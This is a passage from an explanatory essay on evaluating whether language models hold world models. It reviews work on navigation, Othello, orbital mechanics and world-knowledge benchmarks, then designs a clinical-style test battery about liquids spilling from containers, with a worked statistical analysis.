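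The original conclusion still looks right for the other two networks. Only 12.7 and 17.1 percent of their intersections met the same standard, compared with 99.6 percent in the random-walk network, and they almost never completed a ride in the detour test. The random-walk network had more training data, but the most likely reason for its better map is the kind of routes in that data, since shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn.

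Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games played almost perfectly when the researchers replaced some of its moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a harsher test for chess networks, in which an adversary picks legal moves to try to make the network break the rules, and reports that all the networks were easy to mislead.

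Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on Manhattan taxi rides for a network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn.

### From orbits to forces

A more demanding test is whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Planets move little between observations, so even guessing that each planet stays put would score about 0.998, measured against the average position in each orbit. The network's error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error of this guess, so it had learned a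 great deal about orbits.

Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of forces and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, and each of five samples of solar systems produced a different law. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), with no mention of distance. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the software recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

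The researchers tried a smaller version with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, and it estimated most of the other values poorly. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law but failed to identify the task as one where it applied.

A network can predict orbits without using forces. Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and someone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict where it will go next. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that networks can learn either approach. They blame part of the earlier failure on the network's input, which represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions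 were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones.

They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. A network given the last 100 positions then encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and forces less well (about 0.9). A network given only two positions encoded forces (R² of about 0.999) better than the shape of the ellipse. The network given 100 positions made better predictions.

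The two-position result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with only two positions needs something like a to make a good prediction, so the restriction comes close to building in Newton's approach. Liu and colleagues also only read the forces from the network's activity. They didn't edit them or test the network on a new task, so it remains unclear whether it could apply them elsewhere.

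A tester has to specify which world model a system should have. An ellipse is a good model of a single planet's orbit around a fixed sun, but it would fail if a second star passed nearby. A test on ordinary orbits can't detect that weakness.

### World knowledge in pairs of sentences

Language models are harder to test this way because most situations people write about have no complete list of states. Simple logic puzzles are an exception. Vafa and colleagues gave models statements about three people in three seats. The statement "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" implies the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so the same further statements should be possible after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. This 2024 result doesn't describe current models.

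Minimal pairs extend the idea to ordinary knowledge. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small but important way. In Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK), a test with 4,374 items, both the contexts and the sentences to judge come in such pairs. An item might have these four sentences:

- Context 1: The chair is to the left of the desk.
- Context 2: The chair is to the right of the desk.
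- Target 1: The desk is to the right of the chair.
- Target 2: The desk is to the left of the chair.

A strict scoring rule gives credit only if

P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2) and P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1).

Each comparison uses the same target twice, so a model gets no advantage when the target is a common sentence. A model that ignores the context can't pass, and one that guesses will pass a quarter of the time. A model that matches words will do worse than guessing on this item, because it will score "right" higher after "right".

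EWoK covers 11 areas, from helping and hindering to spatial relations. The original evaluation tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. All did worse than people, and their results varied widely between areas. Those models are old, and scores on similar questions have risen quickly. SimpleBench has over 200 questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent on it, and Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4 percent, close to the 83.7 percent averaged by nine people. Unlike EWoK, SimpleBench doesn't use minimal pairs, so this gain is weaker evidence that the models use each detail of a situation.

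Following a story no longer seems to require a large model. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters can track people and things as they change, and that models do this better than humans when the stories are natural. The opening questions about Ann's keys test this ability.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could keep a whole world consistent. The models had to update a described world as events unfolded and predict what would happen next. They did worse as the researchers removed more of the ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking which events caused which.

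Current models are also very uneven on spatial questions. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) gives results for 500 questions about recorded scenes. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8 percent on the relative positions of things but 27.4 percent on distances. Its overall score was 71.8 percent, lower than the 74.2 percent scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model. There were only about 83 questions of each type, but the gap between position and distance is far too large to be chance. It may come from difficulty judging distances in images, or from a poor representation of the space itself.

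In *SpatialWorld* (2026), the best-performing model, GPT-5, completed 14.4 percent of physical tasks in 3D environments. These tasks combine seeing, planning and acting, so the score doesn't show which of these caused the failures.

### A counterexample in algebra

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using the language model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. Such a map can be undone near any point where its Jacobian determinant is not zero. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map must undo the original map everywhere.

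Some functions that aren't polynomials can be undone near every point but not everywhere. The slope of eᶻ is never zero, so the function can be undone near any point. But e⁰ and e^(2πi) both equal 1, so an output of 1 isn't enough to tell which input produced it. Alpöge's map, which has three variables, shows that this can happen with polynomials too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed this with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

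Imitation of text is a poor explanation for this result. Mathematicians had looked for a proof or a counterexample for decades, and they usually wrote that the problem was open. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude about the conjecture, and it answered, as a model relying on older text would, that nobody had found a counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026).

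A map that merely resembled a counterexample would have failed too, because anyone who calculated its determinant would find that it varies. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the actual counterexample is very quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Something must therefore have guided the search towards promising maps. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, so people contributed too. But the map was new to them as well, so their help doesn't make copying a better explanation.

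The discovery is strong evidence that Fable 5 has usable information about polynomials. It doesn't show how reliable that information is, because a counterexample is valid even if the model found it after a thousand failed attempts. It is also weak evidence about the model's abilities in other subjects. In algebra, a few lines of text can describe the whole situation, and a model can check its own work by calculation. A room or a conversation contains many relevant facts that nobody writes down, so whether Fable 5 can keep track of objects in a room has to be tested separately.

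## An evaluation designed like a clinical battery

In a test battery, the diagnosis comes from the pattern of scores across several tasks. The same design can help show what a language model knows about an everyday subject, such as how liquids behave in containers. This subject works well because nearly everyone has poured water into a vase, which makes people a good comparison group, and because a program can calculate how much will spill.

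### Saying what the test should measure

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but only 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured it. About a third compared models with people, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The review covered papers from six leading conferences, so it leaves out most of the tests that companies build for themselves.

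Bean and colleagues recommend first defining the tested ability precisely and stating what the test leaves out. This battery tests whether a model can work out where a liquid ends up after someone pours it, tilts its container or puts something into it, including when details of the situation change. It leaves out boiling, judging amounts by eye, and thick liquids such as syrup. It presents the situations in writing because a model that misreads a picture may fail for reasons unrelated to liquids.

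### One situation, five tasks

A vase can hold 500 millilitres and contains 200 millilitres of water. Maya pours in another 400. The vase has room for 300, so 100 millilitres spill.

In a changed version, a stone with a volume of 100 millilitres already lies under the water. The stone takes up room, so 200 millilitres spill. In a control version, the stone lies beside the vase and the spill stays at 100. If c is the vase's capacity, v the water in it at the start, p the water Maya pours and s the volume of anything under the water, then

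spill = max(0, v + p + s − c).

The tester uses each situation in five tasks, with a new conversation for each:

- Explain: the model learns how much water spilled and explains why.
- Choose: the model picks the amount from four options. With the stone in the vase, these are 200, 100 (which ignores the stone), 0 (which ignores the water already there) and 400 (which assumes that all the poured water spills).
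- Predict after a change: the model gives its own number, once with the stone in the vase and once with it beside the vase. It gets credit only if both are right.
- Spot an error: the model reads one correct account of the pouring and one with an impossible step. It gets credit only if it accepts the correct account and finds the wrong step in the other.
- Act: in a simulator, the model pours as much water as it can into the vase without spilling any.

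The errors for the fourth task can come from real mistakes by AI video generators. *PhyGround* (2026) shows generated videos in which an object sinks into a glass but the liquid doesn't rise, or a full container doesn't overflow. A written account can describe the same mistakes.

The simulator could follow *ESI-Bench* (2026), which represents water as particles and measures a container's capacity by dipping it in simulated water and counting the particles it holds. The right answer therefore comes from the same simulated physics that the model acts in. The model should get only one pour, because if it could pour a little at a time and look, it could stop when the vase was full without predicting anything. Acting may also separate models that perform similarly on other tests, since *Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) found that games revealed finer differences between models than standard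 benchmarks did.

The explanation needs its own score because a correct answer can come with a wrong explanation. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes a test in which o3 and two other reasoning models solved grid puzzles and stated the rules. When the models solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people.

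### What each hypothesis predicts

The tester should write down the predictions before seeing any results, because almost any pattern can seem to fit some explanation afterwards. This battery compares four hypotheses:

- Fluent text only: the model writes plausibly about liquids but has no usable information about where the water is.
- Patchy knowledge: the model has usable information about some kinds of situation and none about others.
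- Poor retrieval: the model has information about every kind of situation but often fails to use it.
- Coherent world model: the model has the information and nearly always uses it.

Patchy knowledge and poor retrieval can produce the same scores. Suppose a model with patchy knowledge understands 60 percent of the situations and has a 90 percent chance of passing any task about them. It will score 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent, on tasks where guessing doesn't help. A model with poor retrieval will also score 54 percent if it uses its knowledge in a random 54 percent of attempts.

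The difference appears when the tester compares two tasks about the same situations. The model with patchy knowledge will pass both tasks on 0.6 × 0.9², or 48.6 percent, of the situations, compared with 0.54², or 29.2 percent, for the model with poor retrieval. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 0.78 for patchy knowledge and 0 for poor retrieval.

All the numbers in this table are invented, including the results for Models A and B. Apart from kappa, they are percentages.

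| Measure | Fluent text only | Patchy knowledge | Poor retrieval | World model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 85 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 86 | 90 |
| Choose | 30 | 64 | 75 | 90 | 65 | 74 |
| Predict after a change | 5 | 54 | 54 | 88 | 55 | 56 |
| Spot an error | 10 | 54 | 54 | 88 | 53 | 55 |
| Act | 5 | 54 | 54 | 88 | 51 | 31 |
| Kappa between predicting and spotting | Too few passes | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
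| Failed predictions corrected after a reminder | 5 | 15 | 80 | 90 | 14 | 76 |

The explanation scores are nearly the same in every column because the question gives the outcome, and a stock explanation about the vase running out of room fits most situations. On the choosing task, a model with patchy knowledge gains 10 points by guessing among four options in the 40 percent of situations it doesn't understand. A model with poor retrieval gains more, because having the right answer among the options may also help it retrieve what it has learned.

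The reminder might be "Work out how much room is left before you answer." The tester must also repeat some failed items without a reminder, because a model with poor retrieval would pass 54 percent of them on a second attempt anyway. Only the rise from 54 to 80 percent is due to the reminder. A model with patchy knowledge would pass about 12 percent when retested without the reminder. These would all be situations it understood but had answered wrongly by mistake the first time.

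Poor retrieval and a coherent world model differ only in degree in this table, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff between them. The predictions also assume that retrieval fails at random, which may be as doubtful for models as it is for patients. If the word "stone" always caused a model to fail, the reminder might reveal this, and replacing the stone with a brick would reveal it too.

### Diagnosing two invented models

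Models A and B average 62 and 61 percent across the five tasks, so a ranking by total score would treat them as equals.

Model A's results fit patchy knowledge. It tends to fail the same situations whether it is predicting or spotting errors, and reminders rarely help. Before accepting this diagnosis, the tester should check whether those situations are simply hard. If kappa is only 0.15 between Model A's failures and those of other models with similar scores, difficulty explains little of the overlap between its failures on the two tasks. If most of Model A's failures involve objects under water, the diagnosis predicts that it will also fail new situations with bricks, spoons and ice cubes held under water, and the diagnosis is wrong if Model A passes them.

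Model B's scores match what poor retrieval would predict on every measure except acting, where it scores 31 percent instead of about 54. The battery includes a control task in which the model only has to pour a stated amount into an empty bowl. If Model B succeeds at this 55 percent of the time, and these failures are unrelated to its trouble with liquids, it should score about 0.56 × 0.55, or 31 percent, on the acting task. Its low score would then give no reason to think that it knows less when it acts.

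The two diagnoses call for different fixes. Asking Model B the same question several times and taking the most common answer should help, as long as its wrong answers vary. Repetition would do little for Model A, which needs to learn about submerged objects or leave those questions to something else. A real model may have gaps in one area and unreliable retrieval in another, so the tester should also look at each kind of situation separately.

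### Situations made from rules

A program can create new situations by filling templates with different containers, amounts and events. The tester knows the correct answer to each one, and exact copies are unlikely to appear in the training text. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) made their test this way, with five versions of each of 880 templates. The templates restrict what can fill each gap, so that only bouncy objects can bounce. A liquids battery needs similar restrictions to exclude cases such as a thimble that holds five litres. The program can also replace object names such as "vase" with invented words, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about vases.

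Bad items can go unnoticed in a large, automatically generated set. In *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023; revised version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), a guide to testing models on cognitive tasks, Anna Ivanova warns against trusting such items without checking them. People should therefore read a sample from every template. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so they don't show how a model handles awkward ones. The vase might therefore hold 485 millilitres instead of 500, with a calculator available to both people and models.

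Ivanova's main example of a flawed test is the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one item, a model must say what is too small in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." By 2020, models were getting over 90 percent of such questions right. Researchers then removed the part of the sentence that made the question answerable, and models still did better than chance. Some of the items evidently had wording that gave away the answer.

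The same check works for the vase. If the tester deletes all the amounts, a model should choose the right option about 25 percent of the time, and a higher score would mean that the options themselves contain clues. The tester can also run a crude program that checks only which words occur. In the test by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, models tended to do better on items that were easy for such a program, while people's accuracy depended little on this.

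### Pairs of situations with different answers

The closest existing test shows why the battery scores the two stone versions as a pair. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) made 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same, for instance when someone pours water into a glass of a different shape, and matched each with a video in which the quantity changes. They showed frames from the videos to 112 vision-language models and asked whether the quantity was the same.

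Models that did better on the unchanged quantities tended to do worse on the changed ones (a correlation of −0.51), and many usually answered "same". Always answering "same" would score 50 percent overall, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three options. When the researchers gave credit only for answering correctly on both videos in a pair, 82 of the 112 models scored under 10 percent.

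Only three models exceeded 33.3 percent on the pairs, which Luo and colleagues treat as the chance level. That threshold is too high, because someone who guesses both answers gets the pair right 1/3 × 1/3, or 11 percent, of the time. Models that scored between 11 and 33 percent may therefore have had some of the ability. There is still strong evidence that models had a habit of answering "same", since they usually gave that answer even when the frames were blank. The three best models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which have successors, so the "cannot" in the title may no longer be true.

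### Ruling out other reasons for failure

A model may fail because it misunderstood the task. Luo and colleagues tested this with 12 models by adding a definition of what it means for a quantity to stay the same, and the results hardly changed. Detailed captions did change the answers about volume and size, but the models then tended to answer that the amount had changed. If the researchers had tested only videos in which the amount changed, the captions would have seemed to fix the problem.

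Each task in the liquids battery can begin with two practice items on another subject, with the answers explained. The prompt should say that the amounts are correct as written, and the tester can ask the model to restate the situation, as with the altered bat-and-ball puzzle. The tester can also allow a second attempt when an answer is in the wrong format.

Trouble with arithmetic could also explain why a model fails the vase problems. A good control uses the same arithmetic without the liquid. For example, a savings account has a limit of 500 euros and holds 200, the bank has reserved another 100 euros of the limit, and someone transfers 400. How much does the bank send back? The answer is 200, the same as in the vase problem with the stone. A model that solves the account problems but not the vase problems can do the sums and follow the instructions, so its difficulty must have something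 to do with liquids or the way the battery describes them.

These controls also help establish whether the battery measures one ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two classic requirements. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Across many models, then, scores on predicting spills should correlate more strongly with scores on spotting impossible spills than with scores on account problems.

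Tasks meant to test the same ability may not do so in a model. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 models text versions of 13 kinds of psychological experiment. Grouping the tasks by the ability they supposedly share predicted the models' results no better than grouping them at random. If the liquids tasks gave a similar result, the tester could still report each score but shouldn't add them up as a measure of "understanding of liquids".

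### Setting the difficulty with people's help

If predicting is harder than choosing for everyone, a model's lower score on predicting is not evidence of anything specific to the model. The tester can try out the tasks on people and adjust them until people average about 85 percent on each, which also leaves room for scores to differ. People averaged 98 percent on the videos by Luo and colleagues, so the questions were clear, but scores that high would make it hard to tell whether people found one kind of question harder than another.

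Tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models their text version of Raven's matrices with and without answer options. Removing the options raised GPT-5's score from 54 to 60.5 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 56 to 38.5. A gap of 10 or 15 points between choosing and predicting may therefore come from the answer format alone. Opposite gaps in two models would be better evidence of a real difference, as a double dissociation is in patients.

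The vase problem as written is too easy for the leading models of late 2026, which almost certainly solve it every time. Adding pours makes it harder and makes it easier to tell apart models that score almost the same on a single pour. If a model handles each pour correctly 99 percent of the time and any error makes the final answer wrong, it will solve 99 percent of one-pour problems but only 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent, of problems with 30 pours. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time on each pour will solve 97 percent of the 30-pour problems.

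Long problems also strain people's memory, so people should be able to reread the text and take notes, much as a model can refer back to its prompt. They should get the same instructions, practice items and reminders as the model. People remember a situation from one task to the next, while a model starts afresh in each conversation, so each person should see a given situation in only one task. The tester can still measure how consistent people's failures are by using matched situations with different objects.

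People need to do all five tasks, since they may also know more than they can put into words. Schwartz and Black (1999), in *Inferences through imagined actions*, studied a problem about two glasses of equal height, one wide and one narrow, with water up to the same level. Which spills first if you tilt both? Many people get this wrong when they answer from a description, but do better if they imagine holding the glasses and tilting them. For a straight-sided glass with radius r and a distance d from the water to the rim, water spills at the angle θ where

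tan θ = d / r,

provided that the water still covers the bottom. With d at 3 centimetres, a glass with a radius of 3 centimetres spills at 45 degrees and one with a radius of 1.5 at about 63, so the wide glass spills first. If a model explains this problem badly but acts correctly, it may resemble healthy people.

The comparison should also cover each type of item, not just the overall direction of an effect. In one experiment used by Hou and colleagues, the task is to respond when an item matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. People sometimes respond wrongly to lures, which match an item from a different step. Models also responded to lures more than to other non-matching items, but they responded wrongly to those other items far more often than people did. Reporting only the effect of lures would have made the models seem more human than they were.

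### How many situations

The number of situations depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose that this is a difference of 10 percentage points between predicting and acting, with the same situations in both tasks. A model passes only the prediction in 20 percent of situations and only the action in 10 percent. The results therefore differ in a share D = 0.30 of situations, and the gap is δ = 0.10. The number needed is about

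n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ² = 7.84 × 0.29 / 0.01 ≈ 227.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. If each task used different situations and the scores were 65 and 55 percent, the tester would need about 372 situations per task. Using the same situations for both tasks requires fewer because a hard situation tends to lower both scores.

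Roll and colleagues used five items in each subtest. With only five situations, a gap of less than about 47 points could easily be due to chance.

The calculation assumes that the situations are independent, but those from one template resemble each other. If m situations share a template and their results have a correlation of ρ, the tester needs more of them by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten situations per template and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the total rises to about 640 situations. With two per template and the same correlation, the factor is 1.2 and about 270 are enough. Writing more templates is therefore better than generating hundreds of situations from a few.

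### Could a lookup table pass?

A lookup table containing the answer to every question in the battery would get a perfect score without a world model. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) describe the philosopher Ned Block's version, a machine whose programmers have stored a clever reply to anything a judge could type at any point in an hour's conversation. Block says it has "the intelligence of a juke-box". In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he used this kind of case to argue that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, because the internal processing that produces it also matters.

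In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Stuart Shieber (2014) calculates how long a conversation a machine could handle if it relied on memorized responses. Speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times each second. A machine the size of the universe, storing one bit in the smallest physically meaningful volume, could handle 37 seconds of conversation. At a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could handle less than six seconds.

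This shows that a lookup table is a bad explanation of how a real machine keeps up a long and varied conversation. It doesn't refute Block, because his point is about what intelligence is and requires only that a lookup-table machine could exist in principle.

A fixed list of a few hundred vase problems doesn't rule out a lookup table, because a table of those answers would fit on a phone. The tester has to draw the situations at random from a huge set after the model is finished. If a situation has ten steps, each with 1,000 possibilities for what someone pours, where and how much, there are 10³⁰ situations. Even at one bit per answer and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the table would fill a cube ten kilometres on each side. A table that scored 90 percent on a random sample would probably need about 90 percent of those answers.

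A much smaller program can pass only by exploiting regularities in how the answers depend on the situation. The obvious way is to keep track of how much water is in each container, but a collection of shortcuts might do almost as well. Changing the situations in unusual ways makes shortcuts less likely to succeed, and measures based on the state of a simulated world can test for them more directly. If the model is open, the tester can also look inside it for the amounts and edit them, as researchers did with the Othello board. Behaviour can't prove that a program has a world model, but it can give strong evidence, which is enough for most purposes.

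### Training on the battery

Once developers know about the battery, they will probably train models on it. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen without cheating. When a benchmark becomes popular, researchers keep the methods that raise scores on it, so the methods gradually come to suit it.

The meaning of a higher score then depends on what the model has learned. If it has memorised the published situations, it will score lower on new ones from the same templates. If it has trained on millions of generated situations, it may have learned the formula for spills. That is real knowledge and may be useful, but the formula doesn't cover a leaking bucket or a siphon, so the score no longer supports a claim about liquids in general.

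The tester should therefore publish the method and some templates but keep others entirely secret, perhaps the ones about leaks and siphons. If a model scores 95 percent on the published templates and 60 percent on equally difficult secret ones, 60 is the better estimate of how it would handle something new. Bean and colleagues also recommend a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep test material out of training data, though this depends on the developers' cooperation. Testing a closed model also requires sending the questions to the company's servers, so a secret template is fully secret only until the first test.

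Training on the five task formats could also make a model with patchy knowledge look coherent, because it would have practised every task on the same situations. To help detect this, the tester could add a new task, such as drawing the vase with the final water level marked, as clinicians have asked people with semantic dementia to draw a duck. The tester should first check that the model can draw a water level when told where it is. If a model that passes this check predicts the spill correctly but repeatedly draws the water below the rim, it may have learned the answers to the battery without learning what happens in the vase.
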